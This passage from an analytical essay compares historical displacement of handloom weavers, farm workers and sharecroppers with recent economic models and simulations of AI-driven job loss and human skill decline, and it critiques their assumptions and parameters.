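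Farmers' share of the population is a simple measure of their voting strength. If House seats had been proportional to that share, farm residents would have had about 100 of the 435 seats in 1940, 33 in 1960 and fewer than 9 in 2000. Their actual influence was greater because they lived close enough together to matter in many more districts than that. The number of "farm districts" depends on whether the threshold is 10, 20 or 40 percent farm residents, so a modeler who counts them over time should keep the threshold fixed.

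### Why support per farmer can rise

Federal payments to farmers, by contrast, rose overall between 1950 and 2000. USDA's farm income accounts show direct payments of about $280 million in 1950 (roughly $50 per farm), $3.7 billion in 1970 ($1,300 per farm), $1.3 billion in 1980 ($500 per farm) and about $23 billion in 2000 ($10,600 per farm). Prices rose about sevenfold over the half century, so the real payment per farm rose about thirtyfold. Payments made up 2 percent of net farm income in 1950, about a quarter in 1970, 8 percent in 1980 and nearly half in 2000.

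These payments do not directly measure farmers' influence. Many programs pay more when crop prices are low, and prices had been high in the 1970s, so the drop in 1980 and the higher payments in 2000 are poor evidence that farmers lost power and then regained it. Part of the rise during the 1960s was also existing support in a more visible form. Congress moved from propping up market prices, which consumers paid for at the shop, toward direct payments, which appear in the budget.

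Still, support per farmer rose over the long run, and the cost to everyone else helps explain why. Suppose the government gives each farm household a sum s and the other households pay for it equally. If farmers are a fraction f of all households, each of the others pays

s × f / (1 − f).

If each farm household receives $10,000, each nonfarm household pays about $3,300 when a quarter of households farm and about $200 when one in fifty does. Farmers gain the same amount in both cases, but taxpayers have much less reason to resist when few households farm.

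Organization matters too. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group tend to leave the lobbying to others because each gains little from joining in, while members of a small group each have more at stake. The United States had two million farms in 2000, but the growers of a single crop such as sugar were a small group. The weavers fit the theory well. Supporters of the 1834 inquiry explained that the weavers worked at home in scattered villages, rarely met their employers and were too poor to organize.

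After 1964, farm-state members of Congress also needed urban votes, and they got them by trading votes. From 1973, the same bills renewed both farm programs and food stamps, which help poor households buy food. A group that has lost seats can keep its subsidies this way as long as it has something to offer other legislators.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. In a World Bank study of 18 developing countries, many with large farm populations, Krueger, Schiff and Valdés (1988) found that governments mostly lowered farmers' earnings relative to those of other producers, through tariffs, overvalued currencies and controls on farm prices. The average reduction was about 30 percent. Support is common in rich countries with few farmers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates each year the share of farm receipts that comes from government support,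 including the effect of trade barriers on prices. In recent years this share has been around half in Norway and Switzerland and around a tenth in the United States.

But the same estimate is only a few percent in Australia and about 1 percent in New Zealand, and farmers are also a small minority in both countries. New Zealand subsidized its farmers heavily until it began removing most of the support in 1984. Both countries export much of what they grow, so tariffs do little for their farmers and support has to come from the government budget. Having few farmers therefore makes subsidies affordable but doesn't guarantee that a country will provide them.

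Countries with fewer farmers are also richer, and comparing countries can't easily separate the effects of the two on farm support. A rich country can afford more support for anyone, and its consumers spend so little of their income on food that they may not notice higher prices. Other economists argue that governments support farmers when their incomes fall behind. That explanation fits the 1930s well but the recent United States badly, since the average farm household there was already earning more than the national average by 2002.

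The money also went to people who stayed in farming. Payments mostly follow acreage or output, so the largest farms get the largest checks, and a family that sold its farm in 1955 got nothing in 2000. Rising support per farmer therefore reflects the political influence of farmers whom machines did not displace, so it can't test a model's predictions about whether displaced people keep theirs.

### Horses and sharecroppers

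A model of draft horses can fix political voice at zero throughout, but southern sharecroppers affected the balance of political power even when most of them could not vote. Between 1890 and 1908, the southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that kept nearly all Black citizens and many poor white ones from voting. In 1940, only about 3 percent of Black adults in the South were registered. Congress still counted people who could not vote in full when it divided seats among the states, which gave more power to white southern voters, including landowners.

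Sharecroppers' political exclusion came before the tractor and the cotton picker, so displacement did not cause it, but it probably affected how displacement happened. The federal cotton payments of the 1930s went largely through landowners, who could keep the tenants' share, and tenants had little chance of voting out the officials who ran the program. These payments appear in the record of farm subsidies as a political success for farmers, even though they were one reason some tenants lost their homes.

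Their formal rights improved just after most of the loss. By 1959 the great majority of the nonwhite tenant farms of 1920 had disappeared. The Voting Rights Act passed in 1965, and within three years the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote in Mississippi rose from under 7 percent to about 60 percent. A model calibrated on the years before 1965 would show people losing their work while they had no vote, and could easily fit a strong link between the two. A model calibrated on 1920 to 1970 would show rights rising as work disappeared. Both would be wrong about the cause, which was racial exclusion and then a political movement against it.

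Isolating the effect of displacement would require comparing groups that had the same voting rules but different exposure to machines. A researcher could study white sharecroppers in states that had repealed the poll tax, or Black farm workers who moved to Chicago or Detroit, where they could vote. People who moved differ from people who stayed, so either comparison would need individual records like those for the telephone operators.

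### One variable or three

Averaging the available measures of political power into a single number would simplify many models, but the average can rise when only political activity has increased. Between 1839 and 1842, signatures on the Chartist petitions rose by 159 percent, while the franchise and the government's response stayed the same. An index that weighted activity, formal rights and results equally would have risen by about 53 percent, although working people gained no vote and no law they had asked for.

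An index for American farmers in the 1960s would be equally misleading. Their share of the population fell by a third, the courts ended the overrepresentation of rural districts, and payments per farm rose about sevenfold. Protest followed a different pattern, occurring when farmers thought support was too low. They blocked roads to hold back their produce in 1932 and drove tractors to Washington in 1979. Adding protest to the other measures can therefore cancel out the change a model is meant to reproduce.

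Each variable also needs its own coupling. The weavers petitioned more as their income fell, so the coupling from income to activity was negative in the sense used for κ earlier. The coupling from income to formal rights was close to zero, because most weavers had no vote and those in Preston lost theirs through a statute. The weavers' legislative results barely changed from the first refusal in 1808 to the last inquiry, so their record provides no example of a loss of legislative success. The farmers' record provides only a partial example, since the Supreme Court and crop prices affected their seats and subsidies as much as their own decline did.

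## Economic models that were run against these series

Economists have already tried to reproduce two of these records, the spread of the tractor on American farms and of the power loom in British weaving. They mostly wanted to know why a better machine takes so long to replace an older method. Their models leave out politics, so they can only help with income and numbers, but this work closely resembles the test that a disempowerment model would have to pass.

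### Farms choosing between tractors, horses and workers

Firms rarely switch to a cheaper method almost at once, though the simplest theory predicts that they will. By one set of estimates for 21 innovations, use took about 15 years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of eventual users. Economists have often blamed "frictions", such as the time people need to learn a new machine or the difficulty of borrowing to buy one. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri asked whether frictions are needed to explain the tractor's slow spread between 1910 and 1960.

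Their model has one representative farm, which rents its land, tractors and horses and hires its workers year by year, always choosing the most profitable mix. Its output is

output = A × power^0.38 × labor^0.42 × land^0.20

where A is overall productivity and labor means all farm work other than driving tractors or horses. Power comes from tractor work T and horse work H:

power = [0.56 × T^(−ρ) + 0.44 × H^(−ρ)]^(−1/ρ)

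Tractor work in turn combines tractors with drivers, and horse work combines horses with drivers, through formulas of the same form. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 + ρ), the percentage by which the farm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1 percent. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate this elasticity at about 5.5 between tractor work and horse work, 1.7 between tractors and their drivers, and 1.1 between horses and their drivers. Farms could easily replace horse work with tractor work, but they couldn't save much labor by using more horses.

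An example with invented prices shows why wages matter so much. Suppose that plowing an acre with horses takes two hours of labor and $1 of other costs, while a tractor takes half an hour and $1.80. At a wage of 50 cents an hour, the horses cost $2.00 and the tractor $2.05. If the wage doubles, the horses cost $3.00 and the tractor $2.30. With an elasticity of 5.5, that change would raise the ratio of tractor work to horse work almost fivefold, even though the prices of tractors and horses had not changed.

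The other force in the model is tractor quality. Manuelli and Seshadri related the prices of tractors sold between 1920 and 1955 to their horsepower, weight, tires and other features, and concluded that the average tractor's quality more than doubled while its real price rose only modestly. A modeler who treats 1920 and 1955 tractors as equivalent would wrongly conclude that farmers were slow to buy machines that were already worth the price.

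### Which results test the model

The farm model matches many things, but for most of them it had help from the data.

| Quantity | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Farm wages, interest rates, running costs, and prices of crops, tractors and horses | Fed in from the data |
| Farm output | Matches the data by construction, because productivity A adjusts each year |
| Ratio of tractor work to horse work | Used to estimate the elasticities |
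| Tractors and horses relative to output in 1910 and 1960, and land's share of output | Used to set the remaining parameters |
| Numbers of tractors and horses between 1910 and 1960 | Predicted, but with parameters fitted to related data |
| Farm employment | Predicted; correlation with the data 0.73 |
| Price of land | Predicted; correlation with the data 0.67 |

The model closely matches the number of tractors, including the slow start and the acceleration after 1940. It does worse on horses, the group that tractors displaced. Its largest error comes after 1940, when wages were rising fast and horse numbers were falling fastest, and the model makes them fall too steeply. A likely reason is that the model's farm can stop renting a horse as soon as horse work becomes too expensive, while real owners kept old animals until they died or went to slaughter. Manuelli and Seshadri also smoothed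 prices and wages over five years, partly to stand in for the cost of adjusting quickly, so their "frictionless" model does include a little friction.

Farm employment and land prices are the most independent checks, because neither series was used to set the parameters. The correlations are encouraging, but correlation is not a very strict test. A correlation of 0.73 means that a straight-line fit to the model's predictions accounts for about half of the variation in employment. Correlation also ignores errors in level, so a model that always predicted twice the true number of workers could still have a correlation of 1.

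The bigger limitation for someone building a disempowerment model is that Manuelli and Seshadri take real farm wages as given and ask how many tractors, horses and workers a farm would choose. Those wages were roughly flat from 1910 to 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled during the 1940s. A disempowerment model has to produce the path of wages itself, because lost income is one of the main things it predicts. Adapting the farm model to AI would mean assuming future wages to calculate employment.

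Because the model takes the recorded wage as an input, a good fit also can't show whether machines pushed people off farms or other work pulled them away. Manuelli and Seshadri take their employment result as evidence that "push factors", the replacement of muscle by machines, did much to move people to the cities. But the largest falls in farm employment in the model come when the wage rises, and the model doesn't explain that rise, which the pull account attributes to factories and the army. The recorded wage also already includes any effect tractors had on the demand for farmhands.

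Manuelli and Seshadri also ran the model with one influence at a time held at its 1910 level, still adjusting productivity so that output matched the record. With wages fixed, the model predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, the shortfall was "severe" throughout, although they give no figure. They describe wages as the more important cause, but by this measure quality seems to matter at least as much.

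Holding the price of horses at its 1910 level hardly changed tractor adoption in the model, because the purchase price was a small part of the cost of working a horse. That conflicts with Olmstead and Rhode's finding that cheaper horses delayed the tractor. Both could be partly right, since the model has a single national farm and so leaves out regional differences. In the South, for example, horse prices halved while few farms had tractors. The calculation also still included feed costs, which fell partly because of tractors.

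### Other explanations for the same curve

An older account starts from farm size. A tractor costs about the same to own whether it plows 50 acres or 500, while horse costs rise more nearly in proportion to the acreage. If owning a tractor costs F a year and it saves s on every acre, it pays on farms larger than

threshold = F / s.

With invented figures of a $400 annual cost and a $4 saving per acre, the threshold is 100 acres. If higher wages raise the saving to $5, the threshold falls to 80. As it falls, the few very large farms adopt first, then the many mid-sized ones, and finally the smallest, which produces the same S-shaped curve as Manuelli and Seshadri's model.

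The economist Sally Clarke calculated a threshold of 100 acres for the Corn Belt in 1929 and found that only about half of the farms above it had a tractor. She blamed a shortage of credit, and argued that New Deal lending and price supports let farmers catch up in the 1930s. The economist William White pointed out that many of the same farmers had paid cash for cars. Around 1930, roughly 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car and 25 percent had a tractor.

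Recorded farm size is also a poor outside cause in a model of tractor use, because it is partly an effect of tractors. In a survey of New York farms in 1926, nearly a third of the tractor owners visited had taken on more land because they could now work it. Olmstead and Rhode estimated both effects together and found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that tractors, to a lesser extent, made farms larger. Assuming the same number of workers per farm, they calculated that without the tractor the average farm in 1960 would have had 239 acres instead of 297, and there would have been at least 956,000 more farms.

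Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, traced the delay in tractor adoption to the early tractor's inability to weed between growing rows, which mattered for corn but not for wheat. Using serial numbers from the four leading manufacturers, he found that 96 percent of the tractors they made from 1917 to 1928 were of this early type, with wheels a fixed distance apart. From 1933 to 1940, more than 85 percent were general-purpose models.

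If this explanation is right, tractors should have reached wheat country first and corn country after the new models appeared. Gross compared about 1,030 Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of farmland planted with wheat. The increase did not vary with the amount of corn. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed. This result held when he adjusted for farm size, spending on labor, numbers of horses, interest rates, farm debt and New Deal money. The 1940 census recorded the age of farmers' tractors, and it shows that farmers in wheat counties were mostly using models from before 1930, while those in corn counties had new ones.

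Gross objects that Manuelli and Seshadri treat quality as a single number that rises over time, although a 1925 tractor was useful in North Dakota and nearly useless for cultivating corn in Iowa. He argues that corn farmers could not have replaced their horses with early tractors at any price. Tractor adoption in the 1930s supports his view. Under the wage explanation, low farm wages for much of the decade should have held tractors back, but the share of Iowa farms with a tractor rose from 29 to 55 percent.

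His explanation leaves much of the delay unaccounted for. He estimates that if tractors had spread through corn counties as fast as through wheat counties, Midwestern farms would have had about 26 percent more of them in 1930. That would have raised the share of farms with a tractor from roughly 25 to 31 percent, so more than two-thirds would still have had none. Small farms, slow learning or the low cost of horse work may explain the rest of the delay.

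All of these accounts can produce the same national curve. Evidence that the national total averages away, such as which counties bought tractors first and how old the machines were, helps to separate them. The same problem would arise with AI. A model that attributes a falling headcount to cheaper computing and one that attributes it to AI learning new tasks could both fit an occupation's total employment but give different predictions of which occupations will shrink next.

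### When the power loom began to pay

The farm model treats wages as set outside the model and uses them to explain how fast the machine spread. Allen makes a related argument about weaving but also explains the high wages. He argues that cheap machine-spun yarn made weavers scarce and well paid, and that their high pay made it worthwhile to develop a machine to replace them.

He tests this by calculating how fast a power loom had to run to undercut a hand weaver. Speed is measured in picks per minute, a pick being one pass of the shuttle that carries the crosswise thread. He uses a standard medium-grade cloth sold in 29-yard pieces. At average prices for 1800–1817, when weavers were earning well, a hand-woven piece sold for 300 pence, of which about 189 pence paid for yarn.

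Allen then adds up the costs of a mill with 100 power looms: yarn, coal, flour for stiffening the thread, wages, the building, the steam engine and the machines. Many of these costs are the same each week however much cloth the mill makes, so a faster loom spreads them over more pieces. His two main results roughly fit the curve

cost per piece = 196 + 3,430 / speed,

where 196 pence is mostly yarn. Setting the cost equal to 300 gives a speed of 33 picks per minute. William Horrocks, a Stockport manufacturer, patented a loom in 1802 that managed about 35, and it was the first power loom to succeed commercially.

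A good hand weaver averaged about 65 picks per minute, nearly twice as fast as Horrocks' loom. The mill made up the difference by running for 12 to 14 hours a day and employing women at lower wages than hand weavers earned. The mill also needed the dressing machine, invented in 1803, which stiffened the lengthwise threads before they went on the loom and let one weaver with an assistant tend two looms. Allen estimates that without this machine a piece of cloth would have cost 320 pence to make, too much to compete.

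The match between 33 and 35 is less impressive than it looks, because going from 33 to 35 picks on the curve above lowers the cost by only about 6 pence, or 2 percent of the price. If yarn had cost 4 percent more than Allen assumes, Horrocks' loom would have made a loss. The calculation supports the claim that the first looms were only just profitable, but it isn't accurate enough to date their success to within a year or two.

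Allen's second calculation is more important for modelers. If weavers in 1800–1817 had still earned 70 percent of a building laborer's wage, as they had around 1770, hand-woven cloth would have cost about 245 pence per piece instead of 300. To compete, the power loom would have needed to run at about 70 picks per minute with the dressing machine, or more than 80 without it. Looms did not reach 70 until around 1820, almost twenty years after Horrocks' patent. Allen suggests that nobody might have paid for the extra development and the power loom might never have appeared.

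A full-time weaver made about two pieces of this cloth a week, so the gap of 55 pence a piece came to about 116 pence a week in extra pay. That is nearly half of the 240 pence a week that weavers earned in 1806 by Wood's estimate, as we would expect if the golden age had almost doubled their pay.

The claim that high wages caused the invention is harder to support. Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who built the first power loom, took up the idea in 1784 after a conversation on holiday. He had spent about £30,000 by the time his work stopped, after a mill using his looms burned down in the early 1790s. Weavers' pay didn't rise far above laborers' until the late 1790s, so high wages can explain why a slow loom was profitable after 1802, but not why Cartwright tried to build one. Allen also attributes the first spinning machines to high wages, but the evidence there is weaker still, because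 Humphries and Schneider found that hand spinners had earned little.

Economists also disagree about when the power loom became clearly cheaper. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weavers could still compete on one kind of cloth in the mid-1830s, and that power looms became clearly cheaper only in the 1840s, when better steam engines cut the cost of power. John Lyons replied that von Tunzelmann had assumed one loom per weaver when mills used two. Allen's results are closer to Lyons's. The estimated date therefore depends partly on a disputed assumption about how many looms each weaver ran.

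Disempowerment models usually assume that the machine share lowers workers' income but is not affected by it. In Allen's account, income also affects the machine share. Machines are adopted sooner when pay is high, and once a machine has pushed pay down, the next version has to be better to displace more workers. This feedback slows displacement and may help explain why there were still thousands of hand weavers in the 1840s. It offers workers little protection because it depends on their pay falling, and it weakens as their pay approaches what they need to live on.

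### Linen weaving in Ulster

Allen looks for confirmation in Ulster, in the north of Ireland, which had a large linen industry. By the 1840s power looms had displaced most of Britain's cotton handloom weavers, but Irish weavers still made linen by hand. Allen says that a cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, and that Ulster had close enough ties to Britain to rule out ignorance, culture or government as the reason its weavers still worked by hand. Labor was much cheaper in Ulster than in Britain.

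The Famine of the 1840s killed or drove out so many people that wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began installing power looms. William Charley wrote in his 1862 account of the linen trade that power looms could hardly compete with a man who worked for a shilling a day, but that manufacturers wanted them once the population fell and wages rose.

This is better evidence that low pay delays mechanization than the break-even calculation is, because the rise in wages came from a disaster that had nothing to do with looms. But linen was harder to weave by power than cotton. Its yarn stretched less, so looms needed an extra roller and a stronger frame. The historian Kevin James has argued that adoption was slow even after it began, because manufacturers still had technical problems to solve. Better looms could therefore account for some of the change that Allen credits to wages. The comparison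 also concerns an existing machine, so it can't show that low wages would have prevented its invention.

The Ulster case shows the direction of the effect of wages on the machine share, but not its size. To estimate the coupling between them, a modeler would need to know how much faster the machine share rose for each one percent rise in wages. That requires yearly figures for linen wages and for hand and power looms in Ulster, by county if possible.

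### Displacement against new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have built a more general model, which Allen uses to interpret the weavers' decline. It treats the economy as a set of tasks, each of which people or machines can do.

In a simplified version, the tasks run from N − 1 to N, so there is always one unit of them. Machines do those up to I and people do the rest. A new task raises N, and the oldest task drops out. If buyers spend an equal amount on every task, labor's share of income is the fraction of tasks that people do:

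labor's share = N − I

The wage is that share of total output Y, divided among L workers:

wage = (N − I) × Y / L

Suppose machines take over a small extra slice of tasks, ΔI. The proportional change in the wage is approximately

ΔI × ln(cost by hand / cost by machine) − ΔI / (N − I).

The first term is the gain in output from doing the task more cheaply, and the second is displacement. If people do 60 percent of tasks and machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks, displacement lowers the wage by about 1.7 percent. Leaving aside new tasks, the machines would have to do the work for less than about a fifth of what it costs by hand to make up for that.

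The first power looms fell far short of that. Subtracting 196 pence from each side of Allen's comparison leaves about 104 pence for weaving a piece by hand and 98 on Horrocks' loom, a saving of 6 percent. At that rate, automating 1 percent of tasks raises output by only 0.06 percent. In this model, a machine that saves little money is the worst kind for workers, because it displaces them and makes almost nobody richer. Later improvements to looms already in use could raise wages, since they increased output without taking over more tasks.

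In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks can offset displacement. If new tasks appear as fast as existing ones are automated, labor's share of income stays constant. The model also tends to correct itself, because falling wages make it more profitable to invent tasks for people, which pulls wages back up.

The weavers' case is most useful for judging how fast that correction works. Power looms took over most cotton weaving between 1820 and 1845, but by Acemoglu and Johnson's dating, new tasks were not widespread until after 1850, a delay of up to thirty years. That delay would be hard to reconcile with a version of the model in which wages recover within five years of an automation shock. But nobody has counted the new tasks of those decades, so there is no measured series for N. Vipond's sorted census descriptions could supply a similar series for later trades, but only from 1851.

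Weavers' wages are a poor test of the equations above, which have one wage for everyone. If weaving made up 4 percent of tasks and machines took over all of it, displacement in the model would lower every worker's wage by about 7 percent. Weavers actually lost more than half of their pay while building laborers' pay rose, and most of the weavers' loss came before power looms wove much cloth. To reproduce this, the model would need separate groups of workers who can't easily change jobs, with newcomers crowding into weaving.

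The weavers' golden age also doesn't fit a model in which buyers always spend the same share of their money on weaving. In that model, cheaper yarn can't raise weavers' share of income, but the number of weavers rose more than sixfold between 1780 and 1820, and their pay rose for much of that time. The model has to let people buy much more cloth when it gets cheaper. Acemoglu and Johnson describe this possibility, alongside the weavers' weak bargaining power. A modeler with only one wage series can make weak bargaining, displacement or too many newcomers fit the low pay. Comparing weavers with factory workers and building laborers would narrow the choice, because all three had little bargaining power but only the weavers' pay collapsed.

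## Simulations of AI disempowerment and the data behind them

Allen compared his model with recorded prices and loom speeds, and Manuelli and Seshadri compared theirs with recorded numbers of tractors and horses. Researchers who model what AI will do to people have no such records. They take their parameters from assumptions, from studies of other subjects or, in one case, from the answers of language models.

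### Decision capacity that can only shrink

Sahoo models governments that hand decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He argues that such governments will chase whichever crisis attracts the most attention, neglect prevention, and lose the expertise they would need to overrule the AI. The argument rests on one equation:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − δ × D − α × U)

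Capacity is people's ability to contest and change the AI's recommendations. D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and U is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so full delegation and disuse together remove 17 percent of capacity a year. Delegation rises as capacity falls and as public outrage grows, but Sahoo gives no formula for this.

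Sahoo argues that once capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any government would pay. He reports that governments reach this threshold after 15 to 20 years with the baseline values, after 40 to 50 years with δ at 0.03 and α at 0.02, and after 8 to 12 years with both at 0.15. Because they reach it in all three cases, he considers the conclusion robust.

The conclusion follows from the form of the equation. Neither δ × D nor α × U can be negative, so the bracket is never greater than 1. Capacity can stay level if people delegate nothing and keep using it, but it can't rise. Any steady amount of delegation, however small, eventually takes it below any threshold, and changing δ and α changes only when this happens. Testing whether the loss is irreversible would require adding a term for training, hiring or practice that could rebuild capacity, then checking whether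 that term is too weak to reverse the loss. Sahoo also reports that a full package of reforms leads to a recovery, which this equation can't produce.

The dates are uncertain too, because the threshold has no stated value. With full delegation and constant disuse, capacity falls to half after about four years and to 5 percent after about sixteen, so the same rates can produce either date depending on the threshold a modeler chooses.

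### Where the 8 and 9 percent come from

Sahoo attributes the two rates to research on how organizations and people lose skills, but several of the citations don't fit the claims. He supports the claim that complex skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice with *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a 2009 article by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues about remembering words for a few seconds. He cites a work listed as *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity* for a figure on what organizations lose when senior staff leave. He also cites a 1989 book for an 8 percent annual loss measured after the privatization of British prisons, although Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

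Sahoo also makes a mistake in the units when he converts monthly losses of 5 to 20 percent into annual losses of about 8 to 12 percent. A skill that shrinks by 5 percent a month shrinks by 46 percent in a year, and one that shrinks by 20 percent a month shrinks by 93 percent. Taken at face value, these sources would imply a much faster collapse than he simulates. The values 0.08 and 0.09 are better treated as assumptions than as measurements.

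Sahoo's check against history uses the US federal budget, which he sorts into prevention and crisis response. He reports that prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in 2020 dollars, and from about 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending. The dollar amounts and the percentages can't both be right. Together they imply total spending of about $174 billion in 2007 and $177 billion in 2024, but the federal government actually spent about $2.7 trillion and $6.8 trillion. Allowing for inflation, his prevention figures are roughly 4 percent of the actual total in 2007 and under 2 percent in 2024. He may have divided by the sum of his two categories, but he describes the percentages as shares of total federal spending.

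Even a corrected series would provide little evidence about the equation. Governments were not delegating decisions to AGI between 2007 and 2024, so the period contains no values of D from which to estimate δ. Prevention spending could have stayed low for ordinary political reasons, such as the caps Congress placed on much of the budget in 2011.

The equations in Sahoo's model track only capacity, delegation and outrage, although the abstract describes feedback between economic, political and cultural systems. The model has no wages, votes or job losses to compare with the records of weavers, farmers and operators.

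### A model in which skill can grow back

*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, has the growth term that Sahoo's equation lacks:

rate of change in skill = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. The first half of the equation represents learning by practice, which slows as skill approaches its maximum, and the second half represents forgetting. The constant ε, set at 0.01, makes it possible for people to relearn a skill they have almost completely lost, but very slowly. People delegate more when the AI's ability exceeds their own and when others are delegating.

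The equation therefore has two stable states, one with high skill and no delegation and the other with almost no skill and full delegation. In a version with 100 simulated people, average skill stays above 0.8 when AI ability is below about 0.8 of the human maximum. It falls to 0.59 when AI ability is 0.85 and to 0.16 when it is 0.90.

Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate β from four studies of people who had relied on a tool. For example, students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it, which gives 0.047 per session. Nineteen endoscopists found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths after 12 weeks with AI assistance, which gives 0.02 per week. The model has one parameter to match one number from each study, so a perfect fit is guaranteed, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that the four rates differ by a factor of about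 25, but that compares a rate per session with a rate per month.

The stronger evidence is mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With internet use as a proxy for delegation, the skill model accounts for 95 percent of the variation using three parameters. Two rival models fit slightly better but use 16 and 30 parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The skill model scores 521 and its rivals score 547 and 541.

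The comparison probably favors the skill model. To predict scores in both Indonesia and Finland, the model needs a different starting level for each country, and its three parameters don't include those 15 starting levels. Counting them would add about 69 points to the BIC and put the skill model last. The gap would be smaller if the starting levels were taken directly from the first scores, but then the model would match those scores automatically.

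The paper's introduction mentions the slave economies of Rome as a case of catastrophic dependence, but Park and colleagues fit the equations only to modern data on skills. They say the evidence supports the rates of forgetting but not yet the sudden threshold. The displacement records could help with one part of this, because an occupation that stops training newcomers loses its skills as its members retire. The model replaces 2 percent of its people at each step, but it does not include jobs or wages.

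### An assumed wage collapse

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, goes directly from AI's share of labor to people's economic power. If AGI does a fraction a of all labor, the human wage is

human wage = w₀ × e^(−λ × a)

where w₀ is the wage before AGI and λ sets how fast it falls. The payment per unit of AGI labor rises toward a ceiling, w∞, as a grows. Human economic power is the share of all labor income that goes to people, including the payments for AGI labor in the total.

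Stiefenhofer's model uses no data and does not specify a value for λ. If w₀ and w∞ are equal and AGI does half the work, people keep 61 percent of labor income when λ is 1 and 22 percent when λ is 3. He says that w∞ typically approaches zero. In that case, people would receive nearly all labor income until AGI did all the work, and his measure of power would barely fall.

He presents the falling wage as a result of standard production theory, but his equations imply the opposite. In his first model, the wage is

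wage = β × A × capital^α × L^(β − 1)

where L is the number of people working and β is less than 1. The exponent on L is negative, so a smaller workforce earns more per person. If β is 0.6 and nine-tenths of the workers leave while capital stays the same, the wage of those who remain rises by a factor of 2.5. Stiefenhofer concludes that it goes to zero. Output in this model would also fall to zero without workers, so firms would have no reason to replace everyone. A production function in which machines can fully substitute for people, like the one in the horse essay, could produce a collapse in wages. Stiefenhofer's exponential rule is an additional assumption, which recorded wages could support or contradict.

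### Simulated job markets

Two simulations from the autumn of 2026 represent individual workers. One of them, *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026), also represents firms. It puts 300 people and 25 firms in a labor market where AI systems apply for jobs. A firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant. It dismisses a person if an AI could do the job and the wages saved over 12 periods would exceed the cost of firing. Firms also add positions when an extra worker would bring in more money than the worker costs.

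When AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, its arrival raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, and AI ends up with about a third of the jobs. If firms can't add positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points. The size of the effect depends heavily on demand elasticity (how much more of a product people buy when its price falls).

| Demand elasticity | Rise in unemployment | Fall in people employed | Positions without AI | Positions with AI |
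|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 points | 21.6 | 245 | 291 |
| 2 | 4.1 points | 12.2 | 250 | 312 |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 2.2 | 263 | 349 |
| 8 | 0.3 points | 0.8 | 277 | 367 |

In Fofanah's formula, a firm that could fill every position for 30 percent less would want about 1.7 times as many positions at an elasticity of 1.5 and about 4.2 times as many at an elasticity of 4. The simulated firms grow much less than that, but those facing elastic demand grow enough to employ the AI systems and nearly all of the people.

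This also explains why unemployment rises by 9.2 points when AI costs as much as a person, more than twice the rise when AI is cheap, even though no firm dismisses anyone. Expensive AI gives firms little reason to expand, and AI still wins many of the openings because it applies to several firms at once. When AI submits one application per period instead of five, unemployment still rises by 8.5 points, partly because human applicants find openings more slowly and sometimes fail the screening.

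Fofanah describes the parameters as stylized and says that the results do not quantify real markets. About 28 percent of the simulated people are unemployed even without AI. His formula also requires an elasticity of demand greater than 1, so it does not apply to farming, because demand for food is inelastic. A modeler could not simply insert an industry-wide estimate for cotton cloth either, because the formula uses the elasticity for a single firm. That is usually higher than the elasticity for a whole industry, since one firm's customers can switch to a rival.

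The biggest obstacle to a historical test is that wages never change in the model. Handloom weavers lost most of their pay while their numbers were still growing, and a model with fixed wages could only represent that loss as unemployment. Fofanah's result for demand elasticity agrees with the early history of the power loom, when growing sales of cloth kept weavers in work, but this agreement covers only jobs, not income.

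*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models wages but not firms. It simulates 1,000 workers whose ages, occupations and pay resemble those in Chinese statistics. In each of five simulated years, a language model reads a description of each worker's situation and chooses whether the worker will learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or quit. Fixed rules then change the worker's pay. For example, successful training raises it by 21 percent, and staying in a job highly exposed to AI lowers it by 25 percent.

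The average pay of the top tenth starts at 5.27 times that of the bottom tenth and reaches 7.66 times after five years. Hu and colleagues attribute the widening to AI, but the gap also widens without it. Across 30 runs, the final ratio averages 7.31 with AI and 6.40 without, so AI accounts for less than half of the increase. When workers choose at random, AI makes no clear difference (5.68 with it and 5.77 without). The effect of AI therefore depends on how a language model simulates workers' choices, and nobody has compared those choices with the choices of real workers.

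The simulation's starting population matches official data to within a few percent, but that doesn't show whether the simulated changes are realistic. One rule gives workers in highly exposed jobs a 54 percent chance of leaving or switching. The figure comes from an estimate of the share of Chinese jobs that could be at risk over the coming decades, but the simulation seems to apply it every year. The number of people in highly exposed jobs falls from 180 to 1 in five years, an exit rate of about 65 percent a year. By comparison, handloom weavers left their trade at about 11 percent a year during its steepest decline.

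The simulation has no firms, so demand elasticity can't affect it. Its workers leave exposed jobs for others that no one has to create, whereas a lack of other jobs was the main obstacle for weavers and for American farmers in the 1930s.

### Economy-wide trends and borrowed guesses

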